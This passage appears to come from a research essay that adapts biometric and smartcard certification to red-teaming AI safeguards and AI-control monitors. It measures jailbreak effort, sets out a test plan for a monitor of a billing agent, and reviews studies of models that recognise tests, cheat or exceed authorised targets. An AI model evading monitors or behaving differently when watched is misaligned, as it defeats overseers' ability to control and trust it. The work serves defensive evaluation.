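| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% |

Compared with chance, expert guidance raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. These figures don't show how much two experts' results would differ.

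Other testers' hours are hard to compare with the institute's because the testers define success differently. The institute looks for answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an answer counts as a success if it gets at least half of an unprotected model's score, and testers report their own development time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the same defence, describes an attempt to estimate hours from activity logs. The researchers divided time into intervals, counted those in which a tester sent at least one query, and chose the interval length that best matched the testers' survey answers. They acknowledge that testers may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the estimate.

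It also matters whether the hours are one person's or a team's. Suppose a tester takes 35 hours on average to find a jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. If five such testers work separately at the same time, the first success comes after seven hours on average, but by then the team has worked 35 hours in total. With 100 such testers, it comes after about 21 minutes. A public model has many more than 100 potential attackers, although most of them are less skilled.

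If a team finds nothing before its time runs out, the result is harder to express in hours. A tester who stops after 20 hours has shown only that the search would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call such a time right-censored. Suppose five testers search one system, with a limit of 20 hours each:

| Tester | Hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Found a jailbreak |
| 2 | 10 | Found a jailbreak |
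| 3 | 12 | Left the project |
| 4 | 16 | Found a jailbreak |
| 5 | 20 | Reached the limit |

The three successful searches took 10 hours on average. That figure makes the safeguards look weaker than they are because it leaves out the two people who were still searching. Averaging all five times gives 12.4 hours, which is also too low because it treats the unfinished searches as if they had just succeeded.

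The Kaplan–Meier method uses unfinished searches without requiring a guess about when they would have ended. At each success, it multiplies the chance that the system is still unbroken by the share of active testers who did not succeed then. Here, that gives 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 30%, so a tester has an estimated 70% chance of finding a jailbreak within 16 hours. The method assumes that testers who leave early would have done about as well as those who stay. If Tester 3 left because they were stuck, 70% is probably too high.

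Researchers in software security already use the method. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies it to how long flaws in the Linux operating system remain unfixed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the chance that testers have found a jailbreak by a given point, and measures the area under the curve up to the limit of the test. A larger area means testers tend to find jailbreaks earlier. The researchers count strategies tried instead of hours, but hours would work the same way. In the invented example, the area is 6.4 hours out of a possible 20.

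If nobody finds a jailbreak, the team can calculate only a lower bound on the average time needed to find one. The rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts, so if the chance of success is the same in every hour, *H* hours of unsuccessful searching give a 95% lower bound of about *H*/3 hours.

Forty hours of searching without finding a jailbreak rules out, with 95% confidence, only an average time to jailbreak below about 13 hours. To show that the average is at least 40 hours, the team would have to search for 120 hours and find nothing. Even this could overstate the safeguards' strength if the best attack takes weeks to prepare, because the chance of success would be low at first and rise later. A time limit also hides differences between strong systems, since one that takes 50 hours to break and one that takes 5,000 look the same after a 40-hour test.

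FAR.AI measures attackers' effort as a lower bound in dollars. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that they found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Dollars can include computing costs that expert hours leave out, but the bound applies only to attackers who search the same way. The researchers also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which UK testers had broken in six hours a few months earlier. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

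### From hours to risk in an example safety case

Whether seven hours is enough to deter an attacker depends on how badly the attacker wants to succeed and how much the model would help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate this. Three of the six researchers who wrote it, including Davies, worked at the UK institute. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it divides a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. The main claim in this case is that an AI assistant with safeguards does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold.

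The expected attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer needs a red team that is more capable on average than these novices and has at least the same resources. The developer hires skilled contractors, pays them a bonus for evading the safeguards and makes sure they own no shares in the company. A public bounty programme brings in more testers.

Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers can work on the requests in any order, split or reword them, and submit an answer several times, getting a score each time. They get at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would have. They can also use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget. When they test a deployed system, they can buy jailbreaks on black markets.

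Account bans would interrupt the search, so the developer tests them separately. The main red team keeps its accounts, while a second team measures how long it takes to get a new one. The developer adds that time to a tester's total for each ban the system would have imposed. If a new account takes three days to get, for instance, the developer adds 12 days to the total of a tester who would have lost four accounts.

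The result is a curve for each tester showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time. These curves are more informative than the time to a first universal jailbreak because they show how testers differ and include the effort of continuing to use an attack. In the earlier example, the curve for System X would stay flat for seven hours and then rise steeply, while the curve for System Y would rise more slowly because every repeat takes work.

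The developer combines the curves and puts them into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to existing risk. The safeguards matter in this model only because they slow attackers down:

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests fulfilled, *Q* is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. The function p_open gives the chance of causing the harm after a given time without safeguards, and p_safe gives the chance with them. If 20 days of work with an assistant without safeguards gives an attacker a 1% chance, and evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches a 1% chance after 60 days.

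Many people give up before then. Suppose ten people a year attempt the harm, and evading the safeguards always takes two days for each day of useful work. With invented chances of success, the model gives:

| Gives up after | People per year | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 60 days | 3 | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 120 days | 1 | 2% | 20% | 4% |
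| Expected successes per year | | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.60 successes a year, and the safeguards reduce this to 0.05. The developer multiplies the added successes by the expected damage per success to get the added risk, then compares that with the threshold. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the developer doesn't respond, the values in the last column move towards those in the column before it.

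The developer therefore tests before release and keeps testing while the assistant is available. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, possibly through a bounty programme, because periodic tests would force the developer to guess how well the safeguards work between tests. If the model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

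The one-month figure is arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices still need time to use the information. A developer who takes one month to respond therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak. The argument thus depends partly on the red team's speed. Even a skilled team would leave the developer too little time to respond if it took ten weeks to notice a jailbreak circulating online.

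The model's other inputs are much less certain than the expert hours. Experts must estimate how many people will attempt the harm, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally better than no model. It at least shows which estimates matter. In the invented example, one persistent person accounts for more than half of the remaining successes, so an error in the number of such people would matter more than an error in the number who quit after a month.

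The argument also depends on harm taking weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats to future work and say the case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. An AI agent with access to a live system might need only one command to cause such harm, so the operator of its monitor could not count on having a month to respond.

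## What the cases share, and a test plan for AI monitoring built from them

In every case so far, the testers chose the attacks and the developer did not. OpenAI supplied the harmful requests for one of the UK tests, but the institute's experts still had to work out how to get answers to them. In most other respects, the tests differ:

| Test | Who picks the attacks | Do they adapt to the product? | How testers record effort | What testers report | What counts as a pass |
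|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO spoof-detection standard | Evaluator | Only if the evaluator decides to search | Six-step scale of attack potential | Miss rate for each attack type | Buyers and certification schemes decide |
| Smartcard certification | Laboratory, starting from a catalogue | Yes | Points for discovery and exploitation | Rating of the easiest successful attack | No success below the claimed resistance |
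| Injection-attack draft | Laboratory, including some the developer did not list | Yes, in limited time | Points on seven factors | False alarm rate and successful attacks | No repeated success at or below the level tested |
| FIDO certification | Laboratory, from a published list | Slightly | Level A or B, set in advance | Share of attacks accepted | At most 7% or 15% for each attack type |
| LivDet and NIST tests | Organisers | No | Not recorded | Error rates by attack type | None |
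| Retest of twelve defences | Researchers | Yes | Number of tries | Success rate against each defence | No adaptive attack works |
| UK safeguard tests | Institute's experts | Yes | Expert hours | Time to a universal jailbreak | None |

The retest by Nasr and colleagues has the strictest rule, under which a defence is not robust if any one of their adaptive methods defeats it. Certification schemes instead try to establish how much effort it takes to break a system.

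No single test gives the operator of an AI monitor everything they need. Smartcard laboratories and the UK institute search hard for attacks but don't report a miss rate for each type. FIDO laboratories report what share of attacks succeed and set limits in advance, but they do little searching for attacks. The plan below combines both approaches. The numbers in its examples are invented.

### Threats and harms

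The plan starts with a document like the security target in the April 2025 draft of the injection-attack standard. The document lists the threats, the assets to protect and the security functions that counter each threat.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its billing software. The assets include customer records, the power to issue refunds and the results of software tests. The security functions are a monitor, human approval for certain steps and restricted network access. Matching threats to these functions can reveal gaps before the company pays for a red team. For example, the company might find that nothing reviews the agent's changes to its own permissions without having to run 200 trials.

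The document should also state what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have full access to a model's internals, those who see its scores for possible outputs, and those who see only the final output. For a monitor, the equivalents would be access to its code and parameters, to its suspicion scores, or only to whether an action went ahead. A deployed agent would usually have the least access. The red team can save time by starting with more access, as long as it records the extra knowledge as part of the attack's effort.

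The next step is to define the attack types by the harm the attacker aims to cause, such as deleting customer records. Biometric laboratories instead define them by how someone makes the fake. This plan uses harms because nobody can list every method of attack, but an operator can list the harms it most wants to prevent. The operator can also publish a result for "deleting records" without teaching anyone how to do it.

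*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) criticises research on attacks against machine learning for often focusing on the model or the pipeline around it. It proposes a definition that links the attacker's influence to the operational objective it defeats.

Grouping attacks by harm can hide a weakness. If the red team pools a method that never works with one that always does, the group's miss rate will understate how well the second method works. The team should therefore record each method separately within a harm and report the most successful one at each level of effort.

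Averaging across harms would cause the same problem. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper from a French AI association, rates an attack's impact on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability from 1 to 3 and takes the mean. In one of its examples, an attack scores 3 for availability and reliability and 1 for the other two, so its overall impact is 2, or medium. The four headings are a useful checklist for finding harms, but averaging their scores can understate how serious an attack is if it takes the billing system offline for weeks without leaking data.

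If several operators used the same list of harms, buyers could compare their results more easily. Biometric Update reports that biometrics experts want a minimum list of injection methods for a similar reason, to give vendors and regulators the same technical language.

### A limit on false alarms

The operator sets the false alarm rate before the red team starts, because a miss rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also known. The operator might choose 1%, for example, if the company's reviewers can handle that many false alarms.

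This plan measures false alarms and misses per task, not per action. At 1,000 tasks a day, a 1% false alarm rate means ten false alarms. By contrast, a monitor that flags 1% of normal actions would flag about 40% of normal 50-action tasks, assuming the false alarms are independent.

The company collects a large sample of normal tasks, including messy ones, and someone checks that none contains a real attack. It uses half of the sample to choose a threshold that flags 1% of tasks, then measures the false alarm rate on the other half. Measuring it on the tasks used to choose the threshold would tend to understate the rate.

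The injection draft's minimum of 300 legitimate transactions is too small for a limit this strict. Three false alarms in 300 tasks is a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. At the same rate, 50 false alarms in 5,000 tasks narrow the interval to about 0.8% to 1.3%. The agent does normal tasks anyway, so the larger sample should take little extra work.

The company then freezes the monitor, including its threshold and instructions, for the same reason that FIDO vendors must use one threshold throughout.

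### The search

The red team now looks for ways to cause each harm in an isolated copy of the system with invented data, revising its attack after seeing the results of each attempt. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the method. People, search programs and trained models can all run this loop. The plan uses both people and a program because each may find attacks that the other misses.

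The red team spends the same budget of hours and computing power on each harm, set in advance. If it spent a month on refunds and an afternoon on customer records, refunds would probably look like the weaker spot whether or not they were. If the team finds no attack that causes a given harm, it reports how long it searched, which is only a lower bound on the effort required.

A person should check every apparent success. Nasr and colleagues did this to make sure their attacks had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring. In the billing example, the checker would confirm that the records were gone and that the monitor had raised no alarm.

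The team also logs each revision and the time and computing power it took. The injection draft similarly requires reports to describe any changes during the evaluation in how testers created or prepared their material. With a log, the people who rate the effort later don't have to rely on the testers' memories.

### Five effort factors

Hub France IA's white paper also proposes five criteria for how easy an attack on an AI system is: time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access. Each criterion gets a score from 1 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack. Hub France IA led the working group behind the paper jointly with the Gendarmerie Nationale, one of France's national police forces.

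These criteria are a good starting point because they cover most of what smartcard and biometric laboratories rate, without depending on physical equipment. The white paper's levels need some changes before they fit an agent that attacks from inside the system:

| Factor | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Resources | The computing budget of a normal task | Several times that budget | A dedicated computing cluster or outside help |
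| Expertise | A weaker model can do it | The deployed model can do it | Only a stronger model or human specialists can do it |
| Knowledge | Public information | The monitor's general design | Its exact instructions, threshold or code |
| Access | The permissions the task requires | Another ordinary internal account | Administrator rights or a practice copy of the monitor |

The access scale needs the biggest change. The white paper's three levels are the general public, an internal user and an internal user with high privileges. An AI agent doing a task is usually already an internal user, so the scale has to start from the permissions the task requires.

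Several biometric factors don't carry over directly. The agent doesn't need a copy of anyone's face or finger, so access to the victim's biometric features is irrelevant. The number of smartcards needed for an attack has no direct equivalent. Failed attempts have a similar role, but the plan counts them in the full-system test.

The test plan also drops the injection draft's factor for scrutiny, which adds points if a trained operator oversees the process. In AI control, that oversight is part of the defence under test, so adding points for it would count the defence twice, once in the miss rate and once in the effort.

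The white paper averages its five scores, which can be misleading. Suppose an attack takes an afternoon and needs no special resources, skill or knowledge, but requires administrator rights. It scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1. The mean is 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the attack gets the same rating as one that anybody could carry out.

This plan instead grades the attack by its most demanding factor, as FIDO does, which puts it in the high grade. That rule is crude, but testers can compensate by publishing all five ratings. If the ratings show that only access makes an attack difficult, the operator knows to guard the permissions it requires closely.

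The white paper rates each attack once. This plan follows the smartcard rules in rating discovery and exploitation separately, but it doesn't add the two grades. It uses an attack's discovery grade while the method is secret and its exploitation grade once the method is public. This assumes the red team can keep the method secret. An operator who doubts that, or who expects others to find the same method soon, should use the exploitation grade from the start.

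Time is probably the least stable factor. Hub France IA calls its own time scale "particularly fragile" because an attack that took a day three years ago may take less now. Experts in other fields share this concern. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips and devices, lists agentic AI as a new topic in a presentation on rating the time needed to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

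### Fresh trials

After the search, the red team takes the most successful method for each harm and effort grade and tries it on new tasks. Only these trials count toward the miss rates.

Fresh trials correct for luck, as in the ISO standard's two-phase search. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of an attack 20 times each, and the monitor's true miss rate is 15% for every version. There is about a 75% chance that at least one version will get past the monitor six or more times, an apparent miss rate of at least 30%. The team would choose that version and, without fresh trials, might report double the true rate.

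The attack type that looked worst during the search therefore has the rate most likely to be exaggerated, and it also matters most to the result. Its rate may also fall in fresh trials if the team tuned its method too closely to the search tasks. All the other types need fresh trials too, because one of them may turn out to be the worst.

The monitor has to stay unchanged until these trials are over. If the developer fixes a weakness after the search, the trials test the old attacks against a new monitor whose weaknesses nobody has looked for. The developer should still fix the weakness, but the red team then has to search again.

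Suppose the red team in the billing example finds one method for each of five harms and tests each method in 200 fresh trials. The threshold is still set to flag 1% of normal tasks.

| Harm aimed at | Effort grade | Misses in 200 trials | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting customer records | Low | 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Issuing false refunds | Low | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
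| Sending customer data outside | Medium | 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Gaining extra permissions | Medium | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
| Falsifying test results | High | 90 | 45% | 38% to 52% |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula when rates are close to zero. For a miss rate *p* in *n* trials, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

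Here *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 200, the ends are 10.7% and 20.6%.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose they were instead 20 plans in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.2 between versions of the same plan. The correction for clustered samples would then reduce them to about 71 effective trials, and the interval for 15% would widen to roughly 9% to 25%.

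### The worst rate in each grade

The monitor missed 136 of the 1,000 attacks, a mean miss rate of 13.6%. The mean is nearly seven times the worst rate for low-effort attacks and less than a third of the worst rate overall.

The plan therefore reports the worst rate at or below each effort grade, as the ISO standard does. These rates are 2% for low effort, 15% for medium and 45% for high.

The FIDO Alliance's public list of certified products gives only one attack accept rate per product. If a similar list gave the mean rate for each AI monitor, this monitor's entry would be 13.6%, and readers could not tell that one kind of attack succeeds nearly half the time.

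The operator also needs to set pass marks before the trials. Suppose it allows a miss rate of up to 5% for low-effort attacks and 20% for medium-effort ones, and sets no limit for high-effort attacks because it thinks the agent could not carry them out. The measured rates of 2% and 15% are within the limits, but the upper ends of their intervals, 5.03% and 20.6%, are slightly above them.

The company should therefore decide in advance whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of the interval. The upper end is safer because it makes a small test harder to pass, which also gives the developer a reason to run more trials. If the same miss rates held over 400 trials for each harm, the upper ends would be 3.9% and 18.8%, and the monitor would pass.

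This monitor would fail the injection draft's pass rule even at the low grade, because every attack in the table succeeded at least twice. The rule is too strict if one failed attempt ends the attack.

The operator should receive the full report, with the methods, the counts and all five effort ratings for each attack. The public version can leave out the methods. For spoof detectors, ISO/IEC similarly allow summaries for general readers to redact or generalise sensitive details, such as instructions for making a fake.

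The red team may also find problems that don't lead to a successful attack. The injection draft distinguishes a vulnerability, which makes an attack possible, from a "technical fact", which is a slight weakness or bad practice that doesn't. For an AI monitor, a log that sometimes arrives late might be a technical fact. It is still worth reporting because a change elsewhere in the system could make it more serious.

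### What happens after an alarm

The trials so far have tested only the monitor, but the chance of harm also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose the agent tries to gain extra permissions, and the monitor misses 15% of such attempts. If an alarm blocks the attempt but leaves the agent running, the agent can try again. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is:

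1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

If the first alarm ends all of the agent's access, a harmful act gets through only if the agent's first attempt gets past the monitor. The chance of that is 15%, however many attempts the agent had planned. The chance that the first two attempts both get through is about 2%.

The same monitor can therefore leave an 80% or a 15% chance of harm depending on the response to an alarm, so a full-system test should include that response. Similarly, according to ENISA's smartcard rules, how a card is used may determine whether an attack that disturbs its chip has to work reliably or is still useful if it works once in 10 or 100 attempts.

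Both figures depend on several assumptions. Each attempt has the same 15% chance of getting past the monitor, whatever happened before. One unflagged act is enough to cause the harm. With the shutdown rule, access ends immediately, for every copy of the agent, and reviewers never approve a harmful act that the monitor has flagged. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the shutdown rule or the attack | Chance of harm |
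|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Reviewers approve one in ten flagged harmful acts | 23.5% |
| The agent can make three more attempts before access ends | 48% |
| Ten copies of the agent each try once before any of them loses access | 80% |
| The harm requires three acts, each reviewed independently | 0.3% |

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate the agent's chance of success over repeated attempts. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same action, repeating a blocked action gains nothing. If the agent learns something from each block, its later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. The red team can measure this by recording separate success rates for first, second and third attempts.

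Ending access at the first alarm also disrupts normal work. With a false alarm rate of 1% and 1,000 normal tasks a day, the company would needlessly shut its agent down ten times a day. It could suspend the agent only until a reviewer has looked at the alarm, but the result then depends on how fast and careful the reviewers are.

The reviewers' job is difficult because almost every alarm is false. Suppose one task in 100,000 contains a real attack and the monitor catches 85% of them. Reviewers would see nearly 1,200 false alarms for every real one. If half of the alarms in a drill were real, the reviewers would probably do much better than they do at work. A better test would mix a few staged attacks into the ordinary alarms without telling the reviewers which are staged.

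An outsider might also set off alarms on purpose to stop the agent from working. ENISA similarly warns that smartcard attackers may deliberately trigger a sensor as one step in an attack. A company that relies on the agent should therefore include a false shutdown in its list of harms.

In the full-system test, the company uses everything that would operate in practice, including the reviewers and the rules for ending access. Each trial is now a series of attempts that ends when the agent causes the harm, loses access or reaches a fixed limit. The main result is the share of these series that end in harm. The operator also needs the monitor's own miss rates, because a strict shutdown rule can hide a poor monitor until someone relaxes the rule.

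### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the monitor and to the attacks known at the time. FIDO's list makes the first limit clear by giving each certificate's software version, test rules version and expiry date. The certificate for iProov's face verification product, for example, covers version 9.0.3 and expires in January 2028.

An expiry date alone is not enough for AI monitoring, because the agent, the monitor and the available attacks can all change before then. The operator should decide in advance which events require a new test and how much of the test to repeat:

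| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a method that works | Effort grades for that method |
| The agent gets new permissions or tools | List of threats, effort grades, and a search for any new harms |
| The kind of work changes, or false alarms go above the limit | Threshold, false alarm rate and all fresh trials |
| The developer changes the monitor | False alarm rate, known attacks and then a new search |
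| The operator replaces the agent's model, or a more capable attacking model appears | Search, effort grades and fresh trials |
| The rules for reviewers or for ending access change | Full-system test |
| The monitor misses a real attack | Whole plan, starting with the list of threats |

Publication requires no new trials, but it can have the largest effect on the result. In the car industry's points system, Breier and Hou show that the state of public knowledge can change an attack's score for time and expertise by up to 16 points. The bands for medium and low feasibility are only 6 and 5 points wide. An attack could therefore fall from 25 points, which counts as very low feasibility, to 9 points, which counts as high feasibility.

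The same could happen to the billing company. Suppose someone publishes the method for falsifying test results clearly enough that a weaker model can follow it within a day, using only its normal permissions and budget. The attack moves from the high grade to the low one, and the worst miss rate for low-effort attacks rises from 2% to 45%. The monitor has not changed, but it now fails the company's 5% limit. The company should restrict the agent's access to the test results until the developer has fixed the monitor and the red team has retested it.

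## Where the comparison with biometrics fails

The test plan takes rules written for people who cast fake fingers and attack smartcards, and applies them to an AI agent. An agent can run as many separate copies, may recognise a test, and can learn from what the testers publish. Its developer may also replace it before the testers finish their report. These differences weaken some parts of the biometric method much more than others.

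### Effort when the attacker is an AI

Smartcard and biometric ratings rely on skilled people and their working hours being scarce. Neither is scarce in the same way for an AI agent. Once one copy of a model has a skill, every copy has it. If a search splits into independent parts, 160 copies can do 160 hours of work in one hour, and the operator pays for computing instead of waiting a month. Copies help less when each step of the search depends on the previous result.

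Each new model also makes skill easier to obtain. OpenAI tested two of its models on ExploitGym, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 30.3% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 42.4% of the time and wrote substantially less text. A rating in human expert hours would not reflect this improvement.

*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) proposes a rating for cyberattacks that use AI. It divides an attack into four steps, from finding a victim to exploiting a flaw, and scores each step from 0 to 3. A step scores 0 if ready-made AI tools exist for it, 1 if the attacker would have to train a model but the training data exist, 2 if software could generate the data, and 3 if none of these is available. The whole attack gets the score of its easiest step.

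The method has not yet been validated empirically, and it suits AI control poorly. A general-purpose agent now counts as a ready-made tool for many attack steps, so most attacks would probably score 0. The easiest step is also a poor guide to an attack's difficulty, because an attacker has to complete every step. FIDO's rule, which grades an attack by its most demanding factor, makes more sense here.

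Testers can instead measure effort by running the search with different models, budgets and levels of access. The invented figures below give the share of searches that find a way past a monitor:

| Attacker | Computing budget of a normal task | 10 times that | 100 times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Deployed model | 0% | 6% | 31% |
| Deployed model that has read the monitor's instructions | 9% | 40% | 85% |

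In this example, reading the instructions helps the deployed model more than a tenfold increase in budget does, so the operator should protect the instructions first.

The table also suggests the best reply to the objection, which is that some things remain scarce for an AI attacker, including access, knowledge of the monitor, failed attempts that go unnoticed, and unmonitored computing power. An agent that maintains billing software can't easily run a hundred copies of itself without someone asking about the cost. The objection therefore rules out the existing points tables, but not rating effort. In the test plan, "more than a week" should be measured in the agent's time, since an agent may do a specialist's week of work in far less than a week.

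Operators would still need to agree on the grades before anyone could compare their results. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security for the money. Standards for "adversary-calibrated" red teaming came second, and threat models of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure came fifth. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, but the need for such a standard seems real.

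### What a red team's failure can rule out

Biometric testers are the same kind of attacker as the criminals they imitate. In AI control, the red team may consist of human specialists, search programs or other models, and none of them is exactly the system the operator fears. If the red team gets past the monitor, this hardly matters, because the weakness exists whoever found it. If the red team finds nothing, the operator can conclude that the agent would find nothing only if the red team matches or exceeds it in several ways:

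| The red team needs at least the agent's | How it might fall short | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The agent is better at writing text that a monitor built on the same model will trust | Use the agent's own model as one of the attackers |
| Budget | The agent runs thousands of tasks a week, while the red team has two weeks | Compare tries and computing power instead of days |
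| Knowledge | The agent has read internal documents about the monitor | Give the red team the same documents |
| Determination | A model playing the attacker holds back its best attack | Train it to attack, and compare its results with those of human specialists |

Skill is the hardest to establish because it includes different abilities. Human specialists may be better at noticing that nobody reviews a certain kind of change, while a model may be better at hiding a flaw in 3,000 lines of code. A red team with both helps, but it could still lack a skill that the agent has.

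In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the expected attackers are novices, so a red team of skilled contractors can easily outmatch them. In AI control, the expected attacker may be the developer's most capable model, which leaves no stronger model to use as the red team. The developer can compensate only by giving the red team more knowledge, more tries or a larger budget than the attacker would have.

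The operator can also test the red team. Suppose it plants 20 weaknesses in a copy of the monitor, and the red team finds 17. The detection rate is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 95%. If the team had found only five, its failure to find any weaknesses in the real monitor would give little reassurance. Even a high detection rate doesn't prove that the team would find everything, because the test covers only the kinds of weakness that the operator thought to plant.

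A test result can fail to hold for a new attacking model even if the monitor stays the same. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the weaker attackers failed in all 100 scenarios, which by the rule of three puts their success rate below about 3%. That bound was sound for the weaker attackers but did not apply to the strongest one, which succeeded in 13 scenarios.

One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly with scale.

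A red team's failure to find a successful attack is useful evidence about the model whose capability the team matched, and about weaker models. That evidence should not carry over to a more capable model without a new search for attacks, even if the upgrade looks small.

### When the model recognises the test

A fake finger behaves the same way in a laboratory as at a bank, but a model that can tell when testers have staged a situation could behave well until it meets a real one.

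Models can often tell tests from real use, and newer ones are generally better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and real use and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest. The paper treats these scores as an upper bound because a model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it unprompted, though the bound assumes the models answered honestly.

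Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of US models within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. An operator therefore can't count on avoiding the problem by switching supplier.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) quotes UK AI Security Institute figures for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

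Anthropic also looked at signals inside Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, these signals suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these findings and complains that the system card, Anthropic's safety documentation for the model, gives little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

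Other experiments differ on the direction of the effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made covert behaviour more common and adding such reasoning made it less common. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which peralice told the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

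Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. One plausible explanation is that a model will push past a restriction it would otherwise respect if it thinks the test rewards persistence.

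The effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *u* of tasks it believes are real and a share *v* of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, the measured rate is:

measured rate = qv + (1 − q)u

With *u* at 10% and *v* at 1%, the result depends heavily on recognition:

| Tests recognised | Measured rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
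| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 1.45% |

In every row, the model behaves equally badly in real use. Testers who know *q* and *v* could calculate *u* from the measured rate, but the estimate becomes unreliable as recognition rises. At 95% recognition, an error of half a percentage point in the measured rate shifts the estimate of *u* by ten percentage points. If *v* is higher than *u*, as the results of Hsu and Arnesen suggest can happen, the test overstates how badly the model behaves in real use.

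This makes some impressive results hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but we can't tell from the figures alone how much of the improvement came from recognising the test. OpenAI is increasingly concerned about this problem. Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* that the company says test recognition increases with each generation and makes it hard to measure how often models break rules in real use. Anthropic was less worried in June 2026, when it wrote that recognition had increased greatly in Claude Sonnet 5 but had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

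The best reply is that a control test can measure how often the monitor misses a red team's deliberate attacks, rather than how often the model would attack. If human specialists make those attacks, the model can't lower the miss rate by behaving well in tests.

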